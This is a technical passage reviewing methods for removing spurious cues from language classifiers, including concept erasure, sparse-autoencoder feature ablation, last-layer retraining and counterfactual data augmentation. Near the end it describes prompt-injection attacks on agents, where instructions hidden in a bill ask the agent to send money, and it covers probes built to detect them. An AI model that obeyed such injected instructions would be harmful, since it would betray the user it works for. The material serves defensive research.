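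The HANS results look better for BERT, but after erasure both models became less likely to answer "entailment" when the sentences shared many words, even when that was the correct answer. RoBERTa's accuracy on swapped-word pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first rose from 80.5% to 94.9%. On the pairs where it does follow, accuracy fell from above 97% to 59.0%. BERT changed in the same way, with accuracy on those pairs falling to 72.2%. A developer who tested only pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow would have considered the repair successful.

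The toxicity results are more encouraging, with gains of 6 and 9 points in the worst group. The type of cue may explain the difference. Word overlap and negation help a classifier compare two sentences, and Joshi and colleagues had found that erasing overlap hurt performance on inference while erasing a planted "!!" did not. Religious and ethnic terms are usually less important for deciding whether a comment is abusive. Opinion words matter most to a film-review classifier, and erasing them lowered BERT's score by about 20 points.

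Even the toxicity gains don't show how much the classifiers still rely on identity terms, because Ravuru and Srivastava ran their test on edited texts for several retraining methods but not for LEACE. After LEACE, the classifiers might ignore identity terms, or they might just label more or fewer comments toxic in a way that helps the worst group. Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy further, to about 72% for both models.

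### Turning off features that people can interpret

Erasure requires someone to name the cue and label examples of it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, designed a method called SHIFT for cases where nobody has identified the cue in advance. It uses sparse autoencoders, which write each activation vector as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature in this text. Most strengths are zero. Turning off feature i means setting fᵢ to 0, which subtracts fᵢvᵢ from the vector. This leaves the vector unchanged for any text in which the feature was already inactive, whereas LEACE usually changes every vector.

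SHIFT has four steps:

1. **Find the features that matter.** The method estimates how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were off. Multiplying the feature's strength by the gradient of the loss gives a quick estimate for thousands of features at once. Marks and colleagues used a slower and more accurate version that averages ten gradients.
2. **Interpret them.** A person looks at the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and at the words it makes more likely, and judges whether it is relevant to the task.
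3. **Turn off the irrelevant ones.**
4. **Train further, if wanted.** The developer fine-tunes the edited classifier on the original data to recover lost accuracy.

Researchers tested SHIFT on biographies of professors and nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did. The classifier used vectors from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Step 1 found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, such as features that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

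| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, steps 1 to 3 | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

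The third column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The original classifier mostly sorted people by gender, and turning off the 55 features nearly stopped this.

The classifier trained on balanced data shows what a developer could achieve with better examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, which is 67.5 points higher than the original's 24.4%. Turning off features closed 51.6 points (76%) of that gap, and further training brought the total to 64.6 points (96%).

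The further training improved SHIFT's result for the worst group by another 13 points, even though it used the same biased data, in which gender still predicted every label. In the LEACE experiment, refitting the classifier on edited vectors brought back much of the gender gap. The two experiments used different models and measures, but one possible reason for the difference is that SHIFT turned off gender-related features in many places, leaving less to relearn. Because the further training retrains the classifier, the result without it is the fairer measure of SHIFT as a patch.

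Features chosen by people also worked better than features chosen automatically. Marks and colleagues used gender labels to select the 55 features with the largest effect on gender prediction. Profession accuracy was the same as with the features people had chosen, but worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower. Single neurons did much worse still, and the researchers could interpret so few of them that they abandoned a version of SHIFT in which people would have judged neurons.

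This is the strongest result for an internal edit so far, but the test was favourable, with only two professions, one small model and an easily recognised cue. Marks and colleagues judged which features were irrelevant, already knowing that gender was the cue. Someone looking for an unexpected cue, such as a news agency's writing style, might not recognise its features as irrelevant. Marks and colleagues also did not test counterfactual pairs, such as the same biography with the pronouns changed. For gender, rewriting the names and pronouns before classification is a simpler patch, so SHIFT would be most useful for cues that nobody has thought to look for.

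Training the autoencoders takes a lot of computing power, though others can reuse published ones for the same model. The autoencoders also describe the vectors imperfectly. In Pythia-70M, the error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation, and anything in that term has no interpretation and remains active after the edit.

### Automating the choice of features

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. They started with a biased classifier, such as one that mixes up profession and gender, and turned off a small set of features related to the unwanted cue. The score reflects how much this improves accuracy on the intended label. They tried sets of 5 to 500 features and focused on 20, which a person could realistically check by hand.

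Turning features off completely is a demanding test. If an autoencoder spreads gender over 200 features, turning off 20 leaves most of it in place. If one feature represents both gender and profession, turning it off hurts performance on the task. A high score therefore requires a few features that capture nearly all of the cue and little else.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on two language models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 2 billion. On the larger model, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested sets of features from a small general set to a large detailed one, scored best. They did slightly worse than other designs on the usual measure, how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs the original vectors with few active features. A developer who chose an autoencoder by that measure could therefore end up with a worse tool for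 removing cues. Simpler methods also beat autoencoders on several of the benchmark's eight measures, so an autoencoder is not necessarily the best choice for an edit.

The benchmark also measures a fault called feature absorption, which could make a patch miss variants of a cue. A feature may seem to represent words that start with "s" but fail to activate on an arbitrary 5% of them, because more specific features represent those words instead. Similarly, a feature that responds to actors' names in general might stay inactive for one famous actor who has a separate feature. Turning off the general feature would then leave that name's effect on the classifier in place, and a person reading examples of the general feature would be unlikely to notice the gap.

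### Removing a concept or a correlation

All the edits described so far try to remove a concept from the model's calculations. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that a fix should instead remove the additional link that fine-tuning created between the concept and the task. They argue for leaving the concept itself available because a pretrained model may have good uses for it.

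Erasing a cue from a classifier's activations can hurt its performance if the task depends on that cue. Erasing negation and word overlap made BERT worse at natural language inference, and toxicity classification sometimes depends on identity terms. This is less of a problem when the cue is irrelevant to the task. Deciding whether a biography describes a nurse or a professor shouldn't require gender, and removing gender-related features from a classifier for this task improved it greatly.

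Gilligan-Lee and colleagues offer a remedy called GRASP, which works during fine-tuning and needs no labels for the unwanted concept:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model in the ordinary way, using LoRA.
2. At each place where LoRA changed the weights, find the strongest single pattern in the change. This pattern consists of an input direction v and an output direction u.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again from the pretrained model. At every training step, remove the part of each update that follows the pattern.

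If g is the gradient at one of these places, written as a matrix, step 3 replaces it with

g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of g follows the pattern. Anything the pretrained model already did with those directions stays in place, but fine-tuning can't strengthen it along that pattern.

The GRASP experiments used models that write text, not classifiers. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. GRASP removed all the harmful answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it cut harmful answers to about a fifth. In a third test, it more than halved a shift in political views caused by training on financial advice from a right-leaning source.

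GRASP can't patch a finished classifier, because it requires the training data and two rounds of fine-tuning. It also wouldn't remove spurious associations that the model learned in pretraining, such as a favourable association with a famous actor.

The theory behind GRASP also assumes that the unwanted concept is present throughout the fine-tuning data and that its signal is much stronger than the task's. This is plausible when every example comes from a source with the same slant. An actor's name that appears in 72 of about 25,000 reviews is unlikely to produce the strongest pattern in the weight changes, even though those 72 reviews were enough to mislead GPT-2. In a sentiment classifier, the strongest pattern might well be sentiment, in which case GRASP would block sentiment instead of the name.

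## Retraining only the last layer

A developer with labelled examples can leave a model's activations alone and change only how the last layer weighs them. This fix lies between a patch and full retraining because it uses task labels but refits only about 2,300 of the some 110 million weights in a BERT classifier with three classes.

The best-known version is Deep Feature Reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022. It has four steps:

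1. Train the whole network in the usual way, on data that contain the cue.
2. Freeze the encoder, which is everything below the last layer, and discard the last layer.
3. Sort a set of held-out texts into groups by label and by whether they contain the cue. Keep all of the smallest group and draw the same number of texts at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer on this balanced set.

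Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the layer on ten different random draws and averaged the weights. Each fit is a logistic regression that minimises

loss = average of −log p(correct label) + λ × sum of |weight|

The second term pushes many weights to zero. This helps because the balanced set is small compared with the number of entries in each frozen vector. The term's strength, λ, is the only setting the developer has to tune.

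The two-number film-review classifier shows why the old last layer should be replaced rather than trained further. In a balanced set, the actor's name agrees with the opinion in half of the reviews. If both weights start at zero, the two halves push the name weight equally hard in opposite directions, so it stays at 0 while the opinion weight grows to 4.62 by t = 100. If training instead starts from the old weights, 4.12 for the opinion and 1.08 for the name, the name weight would still be 0.42 after another 100 units. The old layer already labels every review correctly, so the loss is small and the corrections are weak.

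### Good features with bad weights

Kirichenko and colleagues claim that the encoder has usually learned what the task needs, and that the problem is mostly in the last layer's weights.

Their clearest evidence comes from images. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but this rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Another network, trained on photographs where the background always matched, scored only 38.4% in the worst group but reached 94% on grey backgrounds. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, although they also relied on the backgrounds.

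This seems to conflict with the experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which networks ignored a perfectly reliable feature because a simpler one was available. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar test on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. Some networks relied on the digit so heavily that their worst-group accuracy was zero, yet a new last layer could still recover the harder feature from their vectors. Recovery was poor only when the digit predicted every training label and the other feature was much harder to learn, such as the difference between a car and a truck. A few training examples in which the spurious cue predicts the wrong label may therefore be enough for the encoder to learn the right feature, even if the trained classifier makes little use of it.

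The original results on text supported the claim. The table compares last-layer retraining of BERT with Group DRO (Sagawa et al., 2019), which trains the whole network and gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

| Method | Group labels used | Inference, worst group | Inference, average | Toxicity, worst group | Toxicity, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
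| Last layer retrained | Validation set | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

On toxicity data, retraining only the last layer matched a method that needs group labels for the entire training set, but retraining lowered average accuracy by about five points.

### Groups without human labels

The toxicity result required people to mark which comments mention each of eight identities. In the UNMASK experiments, Ravuru and Srivastava avoided this step. They had already written each cue as a line of code, so they used the code to sort the training texts into groups. They balanced the groups for each cue separately, then pooled the resulting samples.

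With these groups, last-layer retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on toxicity from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. BERT's average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. The automatic cues covered all eight identities except "male" and "female", but the results were at least as good as those with human labels.

Part of this gain may have little to do with identity terms. Only about 11% of the training comments are toxic, and the original BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians. Balanced groups contain about as many toxic comments as harmless ones, so the new last layer labels comments toxic more readily, which alone would raise accuracy in the worst group. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried groups based on ten insult words that name no identity, and worst-group accuracy still rose to 64.8% on average, though the result varied a lot between training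 runs.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, also trace the gains to better-balanced data. Earlier work had found that refitting the last layer could help even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of small groups to large ones in both stages of training, from 1 in 20 up to equal sizes. Last-layer retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the second stage used better-balanced data than the first. On toxicity data, refitting the last layer at a given ratio gave nearly the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio, so the frozen encoder does not seem to limit the classifier on this task.

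### Why inference is harder

On natural language inference, the same method lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and did not improve its results on HANS, the test set where word overlap gives the wrong answer. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. That group has only 87 examples, so the drop is about 21 more errors, but it is still too large to dismiss. RoBERTa's results barely changed.

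Ravuru and Srivastava blame the structure of the cues. In toxicity data, identity terms all push towards one label, and the encoder already separates toxic comments from harmless ones fairly well. In natural language inference, each of the three labels has its own cues, spread over features that serve all three. Retraining the last layer can only change the weight of each entry in the vector, and that weight is the same for every text. If an entry both helps the model compare two sentences and encodes how many words they share, lowering its weight also damages the comparison.

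This explanation is plausible for word overlap, but it can't be complete, because Kirichenko and colleagues had raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on the same dataset by almost nine points. They used negation as the only cue to define their groups, and they refitted the layer on held-out texts. They report that refitting on training texts works significantly worse. Ravuru and Srivastava instead took their groups from the training data and pooled samples for nine cues. A sample balanced for word overlap can still link negation to contradiction, so the pooled set may not have been balanced for any single cue.

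Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the original fitting recipe on their own groups, and the results for BERT were unstable. Its accuracy on MultiNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three training runs, so a single run could have shown either a modest loss or a severe one. In the worst run, the fit had reversed the sign of four weights linked to the cues. RoBERTa's accuracy stayed between 87.3% and 87.6%. Neither model gained much on HANS.

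Equal-sized groups may also be the wrong target for inference. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. They cite work showing that the best mixture contains more of the majority groups. Without group balancing, ordinary training beat every version of last-layer retraining they tried on this dataset.

Rescaling the frozen vectors did not significantly help on MultiNLI either. A penalty on large weights makes the last layer rely more on directions in which the vectors vary a lot, because a small weight there has a large effect. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) rescaled the vectors to vary equally in every direction before fitting the layer. This needs no information about the cue, and it raised worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs by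 13.5 points. For MultiNLI, they suggest that negation may not be a "simple" feature, meaning one along which the vectors vary a lot, and that the task may need it. The second suggestion fits Joshi and colleagues' view of "not" as necessary but insufficient.

### Training a second model to absorb the cue

If refitting the last layer fails, a developer can retrain the whole network in a way that discourages it from learning the cue. Product-of-experts training does this by pairing the main model with a deliberately shallow one. In the UNMASK experiments, the shallow model saw only a list of yes-or-no answers about which cues each text contained. During training, the two models predict the label together:

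p(label) ∝ p_shallow(label) × p_main(label)

The symbol ∝ means the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a hypothesis contains "never", and the shallow model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. The untrained main model gives each label 1/3, so the combined probabilities are also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. An example affects the main model in proportion to 1 minus the combined probability of the correct label. If the correct label is contradiction, this factor is 0.2, compared with 0.67 if the main model had trained alone. If the correct label is neutral, the factor is 0.9.

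The main model therefore learns little from examples that the cue already explains and much more from the exceptions, which is a deliberate use of gradient starvation. After training, the developer discards the shallow model.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested this method and a version that also weights rare combinations of label and cue more heavily. The table compares both with last-layer retraining and with fine-tuning the whole network on the same balanced groups. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs after the ±.

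| Method | Toxicity, worst group, BERT | Toxicity, worst group, RoBERTa | MultiNLI, worst group, BERT | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 0.7 | 62.1 ± 4.1 | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 74.5 ± 1.4 |
| Last layer only | 71.8 ± 1.9 | 72.1 ± 0.3 | 37.9 ± 8.1 | No gain | No gain |
| Whole network, balanced groups | 67.0 ± 2.7 | 71.8 ± 1.7 | 68.6 ± 2.9 | 56.8 ± 3.5 | 76.7 ± 0.7 |
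| Product of experts | 66.0 ± 1.0 | 64.9 ± 1.6 | 71.3 ± 2.3 | 63.8 ± 4.1 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |
| Product of experts, weighted | 64.7 ± 1.0 | 61.8 ± 0.3 | 73.2 ± 1.8 | 65.0 ± 4.4 | 78.6 ± 0.6 |

Weighted product-of-experts training outperformed last-layer retraining on HANS. It raised BERT's score by 12.6 points, while ordinary accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points. On toxicity, however, it trailed last-layer retraining by 7 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa.

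Even the best HANS result leaves much of the fault uncorrected. On pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, the weighted version was right 55% of the time when the sentences merely shared their words, but only 19% of the time when the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise. Accuracy on the first kind of pair also varied greatly between runs. The unweighted version scored 37%, 51% and 75% in its three runs, so one run is not enough to judge this fix.

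Product-of-experts training may do worse on toxicity partly because it suppresses identity terms too strongly, so the classifier misses more of the abuse aimed at those identities. Ravuru and Srivastava compared shallow models given UNMASK's cues with ones given cues from simpler searches. With UNMASK's cues, the main model was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic comments for all eight identities. Its worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 69.3% when the shallow model saw only common insult words.

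For this reason, a direct measure of reliance is more informative. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their test on edited texts after applying some of these fixes. Last-layer retraining and fine-tuning the whole network on the same groups each reduced the average shift in BERT's output by 62%. Product-of-experts training reduced it by 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. More than a third of the measured reliance therefore remained after every fix they tested this way. The true remainder could be larger, because a model that had only become less confident would also show smaller shifts.

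### Doing without group labels

Two other methods need neither human group labels nor cues written as code, and work from the classifier's own behaviour instead.

Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, use the classifier's mistakes to guess the groups. Within each label, they treat the training texts that a first model got right as the majority and those it got wrong as the minority. They then refit the last layer, weighting each text by the inverse of its group's share. If the first model got 95% of a label's texts right, each text it got wrong counts 19 times as much as each one it got right.

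The method also tests the causal effect of each entry in the final vector by setting entries to zero one at a time and comparing the predictions. It trains the last layer to favour entries that are both necessary and sufficient for the correct label. For this to work, each entry should represent something different, so the first stage of training penalises correlations between entries.

| Dataset | Cue | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, Zhou and Zhu | Change in average accuracy, in points |
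|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Identity terms | 57.4% | 70.7% | −2.6 |
| MultiNLI | Negation | 67.9% | 75.2% | −1.7 |
| Yelp reviews | Rewritten in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 85.0% | 88.7% | +0.6 |
| Beer reviews | Remarks on aroma or appearance | 90.0% | 93.0% | −0.1 |

The Yelp result is useful because the cue is a writing style, which masking can't remove. But the gain is small, and Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment only once. The baseline figures for the first two datasets come from another paper, so the differences from the baseline on those datasets may partly reflect different training runs.

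The causal test contributes little by itself. On the Yelp data, it raised worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points, while the penalty on correlated entries raised it by 1.6 and all three parts together raised it by 3.7. The test's small gain is unsurprising, because setting an entry to zero shows whether the classifier uses that entry, but doesn't show whether the entry encodes the cue or represents the meaning, and a classifier may well use entries that encode the cue. The penalty applies while the encoder is training, so a developer can't apply the full method to a finished classifier.

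Zheng, Ye and Zhang, in *ShortcutProbe* (2025), do start from a finished classifier. They take held-out texts with different correct labels that the model assigns to the same class, such as harmless comments labelled toxic alongside toxic ones. Whatever these texts share in the model's vectors may be a shortcut. The method learns a small set of directions that captures it, in such a way that the part of each vector along those directions is enough to produce the shared prediction. It then refits the last layer to minimise

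λ × (loss on the full vectors) / (loss on the shortcut part)

A low value requires the new layer to classify the full vectors correctly and to do badly when given only the shortcut part. Zheng and colleagues used no group labels, even to choose their settings.

On MultiNLI, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 67.0% to 74.3% and average accuracy from 82.2% to 82.6%. On toxicity data, it raised worst-group accuracy from 58.5% to 79.9% but lowered average accuracy from 92.2% to 88.5%. Refitting the last layer with only class labels, without searching for shortcuts, already raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6% on MultiNLI and 76.6% on the toxicity data. In a test on chest X-rays, the method also helped when the shortcut directions were random. Most of its gain on text therefore seems to come from the refitting.

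The 79.9% is not directly comparable with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported. Hill and colleagues point out that researchers group the toxicity dataset in two ways, either keeping eight identities separate or merging them into a single feature. Worst-group figures from different papers may therefore be based on different groups.

### What this means for other patches that leave the encoder alone

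Last-layer retraining also shows what some of the activation edits can hope to achieve. Suppose a patch changes the final vector h into Mh + c, where M is a fixed matrix and c a fixed vector. Deleting a direction and LEACE both have this form. If the last layer has weights w and bias b, the patched score is

w·(Mh + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is another last layer applied to the original vector. So refitting the last layer can produce any classifier that this kind of edit can produce when made just before the last layer. The toxicity results fit this, since last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy more than LEACE did for both models.

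The comparison doesn't extend to patches that act before the last layer. Masking a name changes the encoder's input, and switching off an attention head changes its computation, so either could work where a new last layer fails. SHIFT also makes changes that a new last layer can't, because it turns off features throughout the network.

A failed refit is harder to interpret than a successful one. If a new last layer works on balanced data, the encoder must have learned the features the task needs, and the classifier can use them after a patch removes the spurious cue. If it fails, the encoder may lack the right feature, or the balanced set may be badly built, as the conflicting results on MultiNLI suggest. The feature may also exist in an earlier layer and disappear before the last one. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore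 fits the new classifier on selected features from every layer, and reports significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. The encoder stays frozen, so a developer can try this before deciding to retrain the whole model.

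## Changing the training examples

Refitting the last layer can't help if the encoder never learned the features the task needs. The developer then has to retrain the encoder, and the same examples would probably teach it the same cue. The developer can instead change the examples so that the cue appears in texts with different meanings and with every label. For example, if an actor's name appears as often with praise as with criticism, the name alone doesn't help predict the label.

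In the two-number film-review classifier, the name agrees with the opinion in 90% of reviews. Suppose a developer copies every review, reverses the opinion and the label in the copy, and leaves the name alone. If the name agreed with the label in the original, it disagrees in the copy, and vice versa, so it now agrees in exactly half of the texts. If the weights start at zero, the name's weight stays there throughout training. The developer doesn't have to identify the name as a cue, because the edit to the text changes only the opinion. Researchers call such additions counterfactually augmented data.

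### Reviews edited by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives or raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others recast a fact as a hope, for example by changing a claim that an imaginary world was fantastic to say it was "supposed to be" fantastic. Workers earned $0.65 per revision, which took about five minutes in pilot studies.

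The training set had 1,707 original reviews and one revision of each. The table shows accuracy on separate original and revised reviews, for a linear classifier based on word counts and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Twice as many original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
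| 1,707 original, 1,707 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original, 1,707 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The linear classifier did little better than guessing on revised reviews when its training data contained no revisions. It had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of criticism. The workers left such words alone, so in the combined data they appeared with both labels and stopped predicting either one. Each classifier trained on the combined data scored less than 2 points lower on original reviews than when trained on the same number of original reviews. Adding the revisions to 19,000 original reviews did not lower scores on original reviews.

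The scores on revised reviews may overstate how well the method works, because the same group of workers wrote the revisions for training and testing. BERT could tell an original review from a revised one 77% of the time, so it may have learned some of the workers' habits. But the combined data also helped on texts that these workers had not revised. BERT scored 5.1 points higher on Amazon reviews, 3.6 higher on tweets and 4.1 higher on Yelp reviews than a model trained on as many original film reviews.

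Kaushik and colleagues repeated the exercise with natural language inference. They had workers edit either the premise or the hypothesis, so the same hypothesis could appear with different labels. This made the hypothesis alone a weaker clue to the label. A classifier that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on the same number of original and revised pairs combined. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%.

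### When edits miss part of the evidence

Later results on inference were less encouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared the edited data with ordinary SNLI data of similar size. Models trained on the edited data did no better on other inference data, and some did worse on challenge examples.

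*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how such data can be ineffective. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and a worker turns an entailment into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis. A model trained on this pair learns to look at the verb. But "two" appears in both versions with opposite labels, so the model also learns that the number of children doesn't matter. It may then miss a contradiction created by changing "two" to "three".

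A small example shows how this can make a classifier worse. Suppose that words about the plot agree with a film review's label 80% of the time, words about the acting 90% of the time, and an actor's name 90% of the time, each independently of the others. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, gives each feature the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the feature agrees with the label, and predicts the label whose features have the larger total weight. The last column of the table shows its accuracy on new reviews, where the name agrees with the label only half the time.

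| Training data | Plot weight | Acting weight | Name weight | Accuracy on new reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 85% |
| Plus copies with only the plot words reversed | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Plus copies with plot and acting words reversed | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0 | 90% |

Both kinds of edit remove the name's influence completely. But if the editors reverse only the plot words, the acting words look as irrelevant as the name, and the classifier loses its best evidence. Joshi and He prove a similar result for linear regression, where editing too little of the real evidence can give a model more error on new data than not editing at all.

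They found the same pattern in experiments with RoBERTa. They sorted the workers' edits of SNLI by type and trained models on sets of 1,400 examples. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Training data | Tested on inserted words | Tested on replaced words | Tested on changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Insertions only | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
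| Word replacements only | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on examples of that type and lowered it on the others. Edits that replaced whole phrases transferred better, probably because they cover more kinds of change. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples fixed and mixed in more types of edit, accuracy on MultiNLI rose.

Edits can also strengthen a cue. Suppose "not" appears in 20 of 100 entailments and 30 of 100 contradictions, so 60% of the examples with "not" are contradictions. Workers turn the entailments into contradictions and add "not" to 50 that lacked it, which gives 70 new contradictions with the word. They also turn the contradictions into entailments and delete "not" from 20 of the 30 that had it, which leaves 10 new entailments with the word. The original and edited examples together include 100 contradictions and 30 entailments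 with "not", so 77% of the examples with the word are now contradictions.

The real edits increased the share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation word. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, a model trained on the edited data scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for one trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment.

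The benefit also shrank with more training data and better models. Training on the edited data gave better results on MultiNLI than training on ordinary SNLI data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. With BERT the two were about equal, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% when trained on the edited data and 73.8% when trained on the ordinary data. Text length may partly explain why the method did better on film reviews. A worker who reverses the sentiment of a long review usually has to change several opinions, whereas changing one word can reverse the label of a short hypothesis.

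### Rewriting by language models

Hand edits are slow, so researchers have tried to automate them. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and more natural changes than the minimal edits of earlier methods. Training on the resulting texts improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and unfamiliar sources, and in some settings worked better than training on the hand-edited reviews. But automatic edits can introduce errors. *CORE* (2022), which retrieves related texts to guide its edits, reports that its data are noisier than data written under human supervision.

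Another approach is to reword training texts while keeping their labels. *RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) does this without specifying a spurious cue in advance. It scores each training text by how much its words and their positions differ from those in texts with other labels. GPT-3.5 writes several new versions of each of the highest-scoring texts, and a separate session checks that each version still fits the label. The version with the lowest score replaces the original, and the process repeats.

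The method was tested on FEVER, a dataset of claims that Wikipedia passages support or refute. Negation is a cue that a claim in FEVER is false, because many of the false claims are true ones with a "not" added. In a sample of 500 rewritten claims, "no" and "not" were 36% to 40% less frequent than in the originals, although nobody had told the system about negation.

The effect on accuracy was small. On a version of the test set designed to exclude such cues, BERT's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 66.7%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was 88.7%, so a gap of 22 points remained. When Yang and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on MultiNLI, rewriting the training data raised accuracy from 70.2% to 74.1%. They did not measure how BERT's answers change when only the negation changes.

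A competing method, CrossAug, adds negated claims and altered evidence to the training data. It did better on the ordinary FEVER test, at 90.3%, but scored 63.6% on the harder test, no better than with the original training data. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added pairs contain shortcuts of their own.

Balancing every surface feature across the labels suits fact-checking, because a claim without its evidence shouldn't reveal the label. In film reviews, however, "terrible" is more common in negative reviews because it expresses the reviewer's opinion, and a rewriter that tried to balance it would make the opinions vaguer. Eisenstein's objection to treating every informative word as spurious therefore applies to automatic rewriting too.

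### Matched negatives for injected instructions

When developers know what a filter reacts to, they can build the missing examples. An October 2026 experiment did this for agents, which are language models that read emails, files and web pages while carrying out a user's request. An attacker can hide instructions in that material. To catch these instructions with little computation, a developer can train a probe on the agent's activations and send whatever it flags to a slower second check.

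In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested such probes on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Each model completed about 23,000 runs in AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office, Slack and travel software.

In the usual training data, the positive examples are moments when an agent has just read injected text, and the negatives are other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing position and length, with no access to the words or the model. It ranked a random positive above a random negative at least 96% of the time in familiar applications. A probe could therefore pass the usual test without detecting injections.

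They built a harder test by varying what the agent reads at a single moment, such as when it opens a bill the user wants to pay.

| Case | What the bill file contains | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | A formatted message, signed with the user's name, that asks the agent to send money | Yes |
| Plain-text attack | The same request without the formatting | Yes |
| Clean twin | Only the bill | No |
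| Harmless look-alike | The same formatted message, with news of a rescheduled meeting | No |
| Harmless instruction | A request to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop | No |

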